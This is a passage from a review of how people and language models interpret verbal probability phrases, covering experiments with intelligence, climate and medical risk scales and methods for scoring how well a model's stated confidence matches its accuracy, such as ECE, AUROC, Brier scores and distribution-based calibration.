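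Wintle and colleagues applied both methods to answers from 809 members of the public about the seven ICD 203 phrases. The two methods gave similar ranges, which were much closer to the official ones than Ho and colleagues' results would suggest. The main differences from the official ranges were that "roughly even chance" covered more than 45–55%, and the phrases at both ends covered wider ranges that reached further towards the middle. Both studies therefore suggest that ICD 203's ranges are reasonable through most of the scale but too narrow at the ends.

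However, a fitted scale with wider ends may give the same phrase to a 1% chance and a 10% chance, which an organisation that forecasts rare disasters needs to distinguish. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for extreme probabilities, even if readers don't naturally interpret them that way. They also warn that people may struggle to remember more than seven phrases, although forecasters can make use of nine to twelve numerical levels.

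A scale fitted to one subject may also fail in another. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described avalanches. One took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high to someone deciding whether to cross a slope, so a scale fitted to how people read climate or intelligence reports would assign far too high a probability to these forecasters' warnings.

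### Why most readings still fall outside

Even with the better of the two fitted climate scales, 57% of best estimates fell outside the intended range. Fitting moves a range to where most readers' answers are, but it can't make readers agree. In the invented example above, even with the best available boundary, 21 readers put "likely" above it and 21 put "very likely" below it. More readers would put "likely" below its lower boundary, in the range for the next phrase down.

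Readers interpret the same phrase differently, which limits how well any scale can work. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points. If readings with that spread follow a bell curve, a 25-point range centred on their mean contains only about 45% of them. Containing 80% would take a range of about 54 points, and a scale with ranges that wide would barely have room for two phrases.

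### Testing words, numbers and both

The bracket experiments showed that printing a range beside a phrase helps, but they did not test whether the phrase still had any effect once the range was there. Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested this in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. They analysed answers from 1,202 American and Canadian adults, who first saw NATO's five-level scale and then read about a group of 1,000 displaced civilians in danger. An intelligence analyst predicted either that half of the civilians would survive or that half would die. Participants saw the probability of this outcome as a phrase ("likely" or "unlikely"), as the phrase with its NATO range (60–90% or 10–40%), or as the range alone. They then gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the probability the analyst had in mind.

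| Format | Best estimates inside NATO's range | Average share of the reader's own range inside NATO's | Best estimates of 49–51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Phrase and range | 69% | 72% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 75% | 6% |

Removing the numbers made readers' interpretations much worse, while removing the phrase made no clear difference. Mandel and Irwin conclude that organisations could use numbers alone, at least if the aim is agreement about probability.

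With the phrase alone, the typical reading of both "likely" and "unlikely" was close to 50%, even though participants had just seen the NATO scale. Mandel and Irwin think some people could not turn the phrase into a number. In the phrase-only group, 11% gave about 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimate, compared with 0.3% in each of the other two groups. The wording may also have contributed, because the prediction was about "half" of the civilians, the nearest thing to a number in the sentence this group read. The advantage of numbers remained even when Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who answered between 49% and 51%.

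They also gave some of the phrase-only readers a version of the NATO table without the numbers that officially define each phrase. Removing the numbers had no clear effect on these readers' best estimates. Rereading the full table just before answering did help people who saw only the phrase, but they still did worse than people who saw a range in the sentence.

About 31% of people who had just read "60–90%" gave an answer outside that range, whether or not a probability phrase accompanied it. Some readers will therefore misjudge a probability however an analyst writes it.

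### When the word contradicts the number

In medicine, adding a word to a number can make readers interpret a risk less accurately. European leaflets describe side effects with official terms such as "common", which means that the side effect occurs in 1% to 10% of patients. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of how rules for such leaflets work in practice. In one study, 120 patients taking statins estimated the risk of a side effect at 34% on average when it was described as "common", and at 8% when they saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%.

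Some leaflets print both words and numbers. In a trial with 339 people, this raised estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug compared with the number alone, though only four of the increases were statistically clear. Mandel and Irwin found no such effect for NATO's terms, probably because "likely (60–90%)" agrees with ordinary usage while "common (up to 10%)" does not. If so, a scale fitted to readers is still useful when an organisation prints numbers, because its words don't pull readers' estimates away from those numbers.

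In medicine, people's interpretations of risk words differ greatly from the official meanings. According to CMA Joule's summary of research on risk words, people take "common" to mean 59% on average and "rare" to mean 10%, which is about 100 times the official meaning of "rare". Writers also use these words differently from the official scale. Medical Economics' *5 ways to help patients understand risk* tells doctors to say "2 in 100" instead of "rare", but a European leaflet would call a 2% side effect "common".

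Readers in these studies still made errors when given numbers. Patients who saw the risk of a "rare" side effect as a number still put it at about 2%, roughly 20 times too high if the term means 0.1%. Yang and colleagues also found little evidence on whether clearer numbers change how people take medicines or prevent harm. Ancker, Benda and colleagues, in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, likewise found far stronger evidence about perceptions than about behaviour.

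### Words and decisions

A reader who correctly translates a word into a number may still act differently on the word than on the number. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 people in Britain five lottery tickets, each worth £2 if it won. They told 149 participants the chance of winning in IPCC phrases and the other 51 in percentages. For each ticket, participants named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A random offer decided whether they sold, so it was in their interest to name what the ticket was truly worth to them.

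People priced tickets described as "likely" to win at 140 pence on average, compared with 154 pence for tickets with a 75% chance. That gap could simply reflect how they read the word, because the average reader took "likely" to mean 69%, and a ticket with a 69% chance is worth less. Bodenberger and Thommes therefore compared the percentage group with people who had read the phrases roughly as intended, matching the two groups for age and sex. These people still priced the "likely" ticket 23 pence lower than the percentage group priced the 75% ticket, and the "about as likely as not" ticket 14 pence lower than its 50% equivalent. The other three phrases showed no clear difference.

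Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known odds to unknown ones. Someone who guesses that "likely" means 75% can't be sure, and so values the ticket less. The 23-pence estimate is imprecise, because it comes from about 110 people and plausible values range from 3 to 44 pence. Older gambling experiments found almost no average difference between words and numbers. If the effect is real, though, teaching people an official scale would not remove it, because they would still have to trust that the writer had followed the scale.

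The experiment doesn't show that words always lead to worse decisions. For the 75% ticket, the percentage group came closer to the expected value of 150 pence. But for the 50% ticket, with an expected value of 100 pence, the phrase group came closer, asking for 109 pence while the percentage group asked for 120.

### The case for numbers

Numbers reduce disagreement and also let people check a forecaster's record. Suppose an analyst calls ten events "likely" and six of them happen. The analyst did well if "likely" meant 60% and badly if it meant 90%, and NATO's definition allows both. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Mandel and Barnes that assessed 1,514 strategic intelligence forecasts with numerical probabilities. Researchers can also score phrases by assigning them numbers afterwards, but then an error may come from either the forecaster or the numbers the researchers chose.

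Mandel and Irwin mention Beyth-Marom's suggestion that forecasters prefer words because others can't easily verify verbal forecasts. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research in which vague wording helped forecasters keep their credibility after a mistake. That research is evidence that vagueness protects forecasters, but much weaker evidence that they choose words for that protection.

Readers can also do arithmetic with numbers. In another experiment that Mandel and Irwin describe, people averaged and multiplied probabilities. More numerate people did better when they received numbers, but numeracy made no difference when they received words, apparently because they couldn't apply their skill to words.

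Numbers alone also avoid a confusion that arises when writers combine words and numbers. In "likely (60–90%)", the range defines the word "likely", but many readers would reasonably assume that the analyst thinks the probability could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. An analyst who believes the chance is between 70% and 80% can say so with a numerical range, but not with a standard phrase and its definition.

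### The case for words

The usual objection to numbers is that they look more exact than the evidence allows. The Canadian analysts in Barnes's trial raised it too, and *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reports that they also found it hard to calculate a number when the doubt came from missing knowledge. The worry about false precision is reasonable, but a round number already sounds approximate. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express confidence, reports that people accept 50 as a loose way of saying 52, but feel misled if someone says 52 and means 50. The review still warns that numbers from a machine can suggest precision that isn't there. A model that writes "about 70%" would be open to this criticism less often than one that writes "71.3%".

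A range such as 60–80% conveys the vagueness of the evidence better than a single number, but it is also ambiguous. Mandel and Irwin cite work showing that people imagine different probabilities within a range and tend to choose ones that suit their existing views. Giving a best estimate along with the range reduced the disagreement. Even a single figure can be read as "exactly", "about", "at least" or "at most".

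Another objection is that many people can't use numbers. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, say that many health professionals choose words for this reason. KevinMD's *how to better communicate medical numbers* (2025) cites a finding that only 34% of 4,637 American adults could do simple numerical tasks, such as picking the largest value from an unordered list. But low numeracy justifies the use of words only if words work better for less numerate people. Less numerate readers agreed less with NATO's ranges in Mandel and Irwin's experiment, as they had with ICD 203 in Wintle and colleagues' experiment, and people who answered "50%" to a phrase were no less numerate than the rest. The paper that KevinMD discusses still advises doctors to use numbers, and to keep the denominator the same so that patients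 can compare them. Yang and colleagues add that some readers may understand "10 in 100" more accurately than "10%".

Juanchich and Sirota concluded that earlier research had not clearly established whether people prefer words or numbers, and Ancker and colleagues found only weak evidence about patients' preferences. Writers who are free to choose, however, tend to use words. Mandel and Irwin cite a count of tweets by the US National Weather Service in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words, although forecasters there routinely work with percentages.

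Mandel and Irwin accept words where ease matters more than transparency. In those cases they think an official scale is better than none, because it can at least steer writers away from the vaguest phrases. They add that a scale can make a vague phrase official, and give the British "realistic possibility" as an example.

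## How language models interpret likelihood phrases

Language models read likelihood phrases as well as write them. A chatbot that summarises a medical report has to preserve the meaning of "probable", and researchers increasingly use one model to judge how confident another model's answer sounds. Both tasks depend on the probability the model takes a phrase to mean, which may differ from a person's interpretation.

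### Judging what someone else believes

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) compared ten models with 94 people in the United States. Both read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", then estimated the probability that the speaker had in mind. The sentences used 14 phrases, from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain". The statements were about strangers' pets, flights and cars, so no reader could know whether they were true.

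Each answer's score was the percentage of people who had given the same number for that phrase. If 25% of people put "likely" at 70%, an answer of 70% scored 25. Someone who always gave the most common answer would average 27.6. Individual people averaged 17.6, and seven of the ten models did significantly better, led by Google's Gemini at 25.4 and OpenAI's GPT-4 at 24.4. Two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, did not reliably give higher numbers to stronger phrases.

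This score rewards giving the most common answer every time, and the models' answers varied less than people's did. A model can therefore score higher than the average person even if its answers aren't distributed like those of a group of people.

The models did worse when Belem and colleagues repeated the test with easy trivia, where the models' training data had supplied the answer. One example was the claim that the nearest planet to the sun is Mercury (true) or Mars (false). The question was still what the speaker believed, but the six best models gave numbers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points, perhaps because such a vague word leaves more room for the model's stored knowledge to influence the answer. In a further test with 400 school science statements, nine of the ten models showed a gap of about 6 to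 17 points.

Some gap between true and false statements is reasonable, because a speaker is more likely to be sure of a well-known fact than of a falsehood. But the gap was much smaller for people who read the same trivia. Readers of climate reports also let their opinions affect the numbers they infer, so the models' error resembles a human one but is larger.

The same problem can affect what a model writes. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a headline about scientists who thought it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" this. For a matching passage about scientists who thought it "probable" that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, ChatGPT wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible" link. ChatGPT was right about the science both times, but a reader of the two headlines would not learn that both groups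 of scientists had expressed the same confidence.

Newer models also change the certainty of text they rewrite. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or simplify single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports, or turn them into news. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the rewritten sentences expressed a different level of certainty from the originals, and most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One paraphrase changed lung disease from a possible explanation for an X-ray finding to the explanation. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse, with a Claude 4.5 model having raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

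These changes don't prove that the models misread the hedges. A model could interpret "may" correctly and still drop it because such words are usually left out of news stories. To find out how a model interprets the phrases themselves, researchers have to remove the surrounding text.

### Numbers for single phrases

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 phrases described. The phrases ranged from "impossible" to "certain". In one prompt, the models were told to answer with only a whole number from 0 to 100. In a second prompt, they were also told to give a reason in three or four sentences. Each model answered each prompt ten times per phrase, and the researchers compared the results with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had collected from 20 studies.

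On average, the models put the phrases in the same order as people do. They almost always gave the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but they gave most of the other phrases higher probabilities than people do. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Estimates for "possible" also varied the most, both among models and among people.

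The size of that difference depends on which human average is used for comparison. The pooled list of 115 expressions puts "possible" at 46%, which would reduce the gap from 14 points to 5. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that usage may have changed since Mosteller and Youtz published their averages in 1990. Petridis and colleagues also tried only one wording of each prompt, and another might have given somewhat different numbers.

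Context can reverse the difference. In March 2025, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, put simulated patients' questions to four chatbots, asking what ten terms for medical risk meant. These are some of their results for calmly worded questions about mild conditions, beside human averages from an earlier review:

| Term | People | Average of four chatbots | Lowest and highest chatbot |
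|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 18% | 19% | 18–21% |
| Possible | 43% | 30% | 14–56% |
| Common | 59% | 36% | 17–66% |
| Probable | 70% | 70% | 63–75% |
| Likely | 72% | 69% | 67–74% |
| Very likely | 84% | 82% | 77–90% |

The chatbots agreed with people, and fairly well with one another, about "unlikely", "probable" and "likely". But a patient who asked what "possible" meant could get an answer of 14% from Grok 2.0 or 56% from Gemini 2.0. None of the four chatbots interpreted "common" as 1–10%, the official European range. When the questions sounded anxious or were about a severe condition, their estimates changed significantly for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term.

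Jackson and colleagues got these numbers by instructing the chatbots to give them. Without that instruction, ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 94% of its replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none in 31%. When a patient's wording was anxious, the chatbots were even less likely to give a number, so the patient was less likely to learn what the likelihood word meant.

### Opposite phrases

If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their probabilities would add up to 100%. Petridis and colleagues measured how far each pair falls short:

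D = (average for the phrase) + (average for its opposite) − 100

For "likely" and "unlikely", D was −15 for people and −4.3 for the models, which means that people's average probabilities for the two words add up to 85% and the models' to about 96%. The models are more symmetrical than people only because their total is 11 points higher. Individual models differed widely, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points around the models' average.

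People infer a probability 15 points higher from "unlikely to be false" than from "likely to be true", but for the average model the difference is only about 4 points. Swapping one phrase for the other would therefore change the meaning little for the model but considerably for its readers.

In their abstract, Petridis and colleagues report a "systematic upward bias" for negative phrases such as "unlikely" and "improbable". Their analysis supports this, but it also finds an upward bias for "likely" and "probable". The evidence that the bias is larger for negative phrases is weak. The difference averaged 2.1 points, with a median of 0.9, and was no longer statistically clear when models gave reasons. In the analysis, they call it "suggestive rather than established". Avoiding negative phrases may therefore not bring a model's readings closer to people's.

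Asking for reasons made most models' answers more consistent, but it also increased the differences between models and didn't remove the upward bias. It sometimes caused new errors. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, answered 50% for "impossible" in some trials because it had no further context, and it reversed the scale in at least one trial. An open OpenAI model gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% after working out how often anyone would type the text of the prompt.

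Several of the larger models gave almost the same number every time for most phrases, but their answers for "possible" varied much more once they had to explain their reasoning. The models may have been switching between the word's two common meanings. Ten answers per phrase are too few to confirm this.

### From a number to a word and back

A model might convert phrases into numbers sensibly but use a different standard when it converts numbers into phrases. To test for this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described it as a probability. In a separate query, they gave the model the phrase it had chosen and asked for a number. If the model calls 72 "likely" and then puts "likely" at 70, the error is 2 points. Each model did this 150 times.

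Two reference points help in interpreting the average error. A model that ignored the original number and always came back with 50 would be wrong by 25 points on average, so any useful model has to beat that. At the other extreme, even a perfectly consistent model makes some error if it uses only a few phrases. Suppose it can give back only k different numbers, evenly spaced. Each one has to cover a band 100 ÷ k points wide, and a random number in that band is on average a quarter of the band's width from its middle:

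smallest possible average error = 25 ÷ k

With five numbers to choose from, a model can't do better than 5 points. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Different numbers given back | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
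| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

The larger models' answers were close to the original numbers. Four models did worse than always answering 50, but only Mistral 7B's answers clearly matched the original numbers no better than a random shuffle of those answers. Larger models also seem to do better within a family. The error was 4.6 points for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. Gemma 4 8B's errors came partly from inconsistent wording, since it used about three different phrases in five attempts at the same number.

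A small error shows that a model converts between probabilities and phrases consistently, but it doesn't show that the model uses those phrases the way people do. A model that called a 70% chance "unlikely" and then translated "unlikely" back as 70% would have zero error but would badly mislead its readers.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Many organisations would want a model to pick its likelihood phrase from an official list. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models on this task, most of them small. They gave the models simulated output from a forecasting program that runs many times and produces a slightly different probability each time. A prompt might list 100 values such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The model had to summarise the values with one of the IPCC's seven main likelihood phrases, and describe how uncertain the forecast was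 with one of seven terms from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

The 100 forecasts combined ten probabilities (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%) with ten degrees of scatter. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues presented them in six contexts: floods, cancer, severe drug allergy, gambling, restaurant recommendations and hikes to see the northern lights. They repeated each query ten times at each of ten levels of randomness in the model's output.

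Their calibration score is narrower than calibration in the usual sense. It starts with the share of forecast pairs with different phrases in which the stronger phrase went to the higher probability, with ties counting half. Suppose a model calls 15% "unlikely", 35% "very likely" and 45% "likely". Two of the three pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.67. This is then reduced if the model left some phrases unused. For a model that used three of the seven, the multiplier is log 3 ÷ log 7, or 0.56, which is also the highest score it could get with a perfect order. The final score in this example is 0.38.

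| Model | Likelihood score | Uncertainty score | Same likelihood phrase when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

The last column is the share of pairs of repeated answers that matched. DeepSeek R1 7B, a small version of DeepSeek R1, almost always repeated its choice, but its choices followed the probabilities poorly. A developer who checked only whether its answers were stable would have missed this problem. The setting also affected most models' scores, though high stakes did not consistently raise or lower them.

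The score depends only on order, so a model could call 55% "virtually certain" without losing points, as long as it never gave a weaker phrase to a higher number. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also compared the models' choices with published probabilities for the phrases. The published probabilities for GPT-5.4's phrases differed from the forecast probabilities by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 24 to 41 points for the other models. The low scores reflect real errors as well as the penalty for unused phrases.

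The models tended to choose phrases that were too strong for the number. Petridis and colleagues' results would lead one to expect the opposite. A model that reads "likely" as a higher number than people do should use the word only for higher probabilities, so its readers should underestimate those probabilities. The two experiments used different models, prompts and human values, so they don't contradict each other, but a developer can't predict whether a model's wording will be too strong or too weak by asking it what the words mean.

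All nine models did poorly at describing uncertainty, mostly using moderate terms such as "somewhat certain". This is partly because of how the researchers defined uncertainty. They scored the terms against a setting that controls how tightly the values cluster, but the visible scatter also depends on the probability. At the loosest setting, the values have a standard deviation of about 7 points when the probability is 50%, and half that when it is 5%. A model that sensibly judged uncertainty by the visible scatter would therefore lose marks. When the researchers scored the models by scatter instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

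No model improved when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues put the exact probability and clustering setting in the prompt, which meant the models no longer had to work out the summary from 100 raw values. For likelihood, this is strong evidence that the difficulty lies in choosing the word. A developer who already has the number can avoid this difficulty by having ordinary code look up the phrase in a table.

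### Standing in for a human reader

Asking people what a text conveys is slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a model instead. There is decent evidence that this works for estimating how people interpret a text on average. In the 2026 study of rewriting, 129 people and GPT-5.4 mini compared the certainty of pairs of texts. The model's judgments had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the human consensus, versus 0.34 for a typical individual. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) also checks its model judges against averaged human ratings.

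A model's match with the average human interpretation doesn't show how much readers disagree, and neither does running the model many times. In *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, repeated answers from GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability found among people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus, even though such models tracked the human averages reasonably well. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model gave the highest possible rating to every sentence containing "only". Neither test was about likelihood phrases, but Belem and colleagues found the same lack of variety for those phrases in 2024. Repeated runs of one model mostly add noise around a single understanding of a word, rather than reproducing the different understandings that make people's answers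 vary.

A model that doesn't reproduce readers' disagreement about a phrase can mispredict how they will act on it. Suppose 100 patients read that a treatment is "likely" to work, and each will accept it if they think the chance is at least 60% and refuse otherwise. On average they take "likely" to mean 66%, but 30 of them take it to mean less than 60%. A model that always answers 66% would match the average but predict that all 100 will accept, when 30 will refuse.

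A model's own knowledge causes a different error, which can make badly worded answers look good. Imagine a chatbot that hedges 100 answers with "possible", of which 50 are true. The wording doesn't help human readers tell the true answers from the false ones. But if the model judging the wording knows the facts, it might read "possible" as 65% in the true answers and 15% in the false ones. The chatbot would then seem to express more confidence when it is right, even though it used the same word every time. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tries to prevent this with a prompt that tells the judging model to ignore what it knows and gives it the average and spread of human ratings for various phrases. Petridis and colleagues tested phrases without any statement attached, so their results can't show whether newer models still make this error.

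Researchers can reasonably use a model to estimate how the average reader interprets a common likelihood phrase if they have compared that model with people on similar text and checked that its interpretations don't depend on whether the claims are true. A model is a poor guide to how much readers differ. To estimate how many patients will take "unlikely" to mean 40%, researchers need answers from patients, or at least a record of how widely people's answers have varied for that phrase.

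## How to score confidence stated in words

The score a model gets when its likelihood phrases are checked against the facts depends on the table used to turn each phrase into a number, as it does for an intelligence analyst. Suppose a model calls 100 claims "likely" and 65 of them are true. The model is overconfident by 5 points if "likely" counts as 70%, and by 15 points if it counts as 80%. On the American intelligence scale, "likely" covers 55–80%, so the model has made no error.

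Scoring a model against the intelligence scale is fair if the reader knows the scale and the model was supposed to follow it. The number that ordinary readers infer is a better choice for the public. With the pooled average of 66%, the model is off by only 1 point. A table of ranges is also more forgiving than a table of single numbers, because "likely" claims could be true 56% or 79% of the time without counting as an error.

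The table also needs a number for answers that contain no likelihood phrase. Researchers usually count a flat statement as almost 100%. If a model's flat statements are true 80% of the time, that makes it overconfident by nearly 20 points, but by only 10 if readers take a flat statement to mean 90%. Many models rarely hedge, so this number can affect the total more than the number for "likely". Refusals also need a rule. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) told human raters to score refusals as 0, since they were rating confidence in an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instead tells its judging models to score a refusal near 100 if it firmly states that there is too little information, which rates confidence in that statement.

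### Expected calibration error

The most common score is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Researchers sort claims into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group, and weight it by the group's size:

ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Here is an invented example with 200 claims, in which each phrase forms one group:

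| Phrase | Confidence | Claims | True | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 45% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| Likely | 70% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 5 points | 2.5 |
| Very likely | 85% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 15 points | 4.5 |

The ECE is 8 points, which papers usually write as 0.08. If "likely" counted as 80%, it would be 13 points.

The ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The model is underconfident when it writes "possible" and overconfident with the other two phrases, but all three gaps raise the score. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a group. If a researcher put "possible" and "likely" in one group, its average confidence would be 63% and its accuracy 61%, and the ECE would fall from 8 points to 6.

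Chance also adds to the score. If a model's "likely" claims are true exactly 70% of the time in the long run, the share that are true in a batch of 100 will still differ from 70% by 3 to 4 points on average. For 40 claims at 45%, the average difference is about 6 points. So the two 5-point gaps in the table could easily be due to chance, but the 15-point gap for "very likely" almost certainly isn't.

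### A perfect score that tells readers nothing

ECE doesn't penalise the uniform hedging described earlier. A model that is right 66% of the time and calls every claim "likely" has an ECE of zero if the table maps "likely" to 66%.

The usual measure of discrimination, or how well a model's phrases separate true claims from false ones, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a stronger phrase than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. A model that calls every claim "likely" scores 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

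In the example with three phrases, 127 claims are true and 73 are false, which makes 9,271 pairs. The true claim has the stronger phrase in 3,610 pairs, and the two phrases are the same in 3,431:

AUROC = (3,610 + 3,431 ÷ 2) ÷ 9,271 = 0.57

This model's AUROC of 0.57 means that its phrases barely separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which the ECE of 8 points didn't show. AUROC depends only on the order of the phrases, so it stays the same whether "likely" counts as 70% or 80%. For the same reason, a model that ranks its claims correctly but words all of them too strongly can still have a high AUROC.

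The two measures can rank methods differently. When Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on real search questions, its hedged wording had an ECE of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.60, while its numerical confidence had a worse ECE (0.32) but a better AUROC (0.74). A developer who wants to flag doubtful answers for checking might prefer the numbers, and could correct their general overconfidence afterwards. Tao and colleagues also leave refusals out of the ECE but count them as zero confidence in the AUROC, so the two scores cover different sets of answers.

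The Brier score penalizes both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. If "likely" is read as 66%, a model that calls everything "likely" and is right 66% of the time scores 0.22, although its ECE is zero. If it gave every true claim a probability of 1 and every false claim a probability of 0, it would score 0.

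### Phrases as distributions

All these calculations assign each phrase one number, although readers disagree about what the phrase means. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) instead represents each phrase as a probability distribution. For medical reports, it uses a survey of how 142 radiologists understood phrases used in their profession. For "possibly", 17.6% of the radiologists chose a probability of 10–25%, 16.9% chose 25–75%, and a few chose less than 5% or more than 75%.

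Wang and colleagues then fitted a beta distribution to the answers for each phrase. This is a smooth curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. To find them, they matched the curve's mean m and variance v to those of the survey answers:

α = m × [m(1 − m) ÷ v − 1]

β = (1 − m) × [m(1 − m) ÷ v − 1]

If readings of a phrase average 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the matching beta distribution has α = 5.8 and β = 2.5. This curve is a probability distribution, unlike a membership function. A wide curve can mean that people disagree or that each person has a range in mind, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two.

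With a distribution for each phrase, one claim counts toward several groups at once. Suppose 20% of readers take "likely" to mean 50%, half take it to mean 70%, and 30% take it to mean 90%. Each "likely" claim then counts as 0.2 of a claim at 50%, 0.5 at 70% and 0.3 at 90%. Suppose also that half of readers take "possible" to mean 30%, 40% take it to mean 50%, and 10% take it to mean 70%. If a model makes 100 claims with each phrase, and 65 of the "likely" claims and 40 of the "possible" ones are true, the groups look like this:

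| Reading | "Likely" claims counted | "Possible" claims counted | True claims counted | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 29 | 48% | 2 points |
| 70% | 50 | 10 | 36.5 | 61% | 9 points |
| 90% | 30 | 0 | 19.5 | 65% | 25 points |

The generalised error is 9.5 points, the average gap weighted by the number of claims counted in each row. Wang and colleagues do the same calculation with 100 groups, each one percentage point wide. If every phrase has a single value, the generalised error equals the ordinary ECE.

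Scoring the same claims by the phrases' average readings (72% and 42%) would give an error of only 4.5 points. The generalised error is larger mainly because some readers take "likely" to mean 90%, which the model's record doesn't justify. Even if exactly 72% of the "likely" claims were true, those readers would be overconfident. The generalised error therefore combines the model's mistakes with disagreement among readers, and a developer who wants to reduce it may have to choose phrases that readers interpret more consistently.

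Some errors still cancel out. The 50% row combines "likely" claims that are true 65% of the time with "possible" claims that are true 40% of the time, so it looks almost perfect. A reader who takes either phrase to mean 50% is still wrong by at least 10 points.

The source of the distributions affects the score too. Wang and colleagues had models choose either from phrases in a public survey, with distributions fitted to people's answers, or from 12 phrases whose distributions GPT-4o had made up. On science questions, GPT-4o's error was 0.20 with the survey phrases and 0.11 with its own list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did better with GPT-4o's list. Because the phrases and distributions both changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distributions. The lower error also isn't evidence that people would understand the answers better, because they don't use GPT-4o's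 distributions to interpret the phrases.

### Replacing one phrase with another

If a forecaster gives numbers that are too high, someone can correct them with a formula. A radiologist who writes "likely" too often needs advice about words. Wang and colleagues produce such advice in three steps:

1. For every pair of phrases, they calculate how the generalised error would change if the speaker always replaced the first phrase with the second. They divide this change by the first phrase's share of all uses, to get a cost per use.
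2. They search for the set of replacements with the lowest total cost, with a penalty for changing the speaker's overall mix of phrases too much. The mathematics, called optimal transport, was developed for problems such as moving goods as cheaply as possible.
3. They report the result as shares, such as "replace 30% of your uses of 'likely' with 'maybe'".

Wang and colleagues don't specify which 30% to replace. If the speaker picks them at random, the claims still called "likely" will be true no more often than before. They chose settings that discourage replacing a phrase only some of the time, so most of their advice is to replace a phrase entirely. But if two phrases both become "may", readers can no longer tell them apart. They also warn against turning every "present" into "maybe", because the reports would become much less informative.

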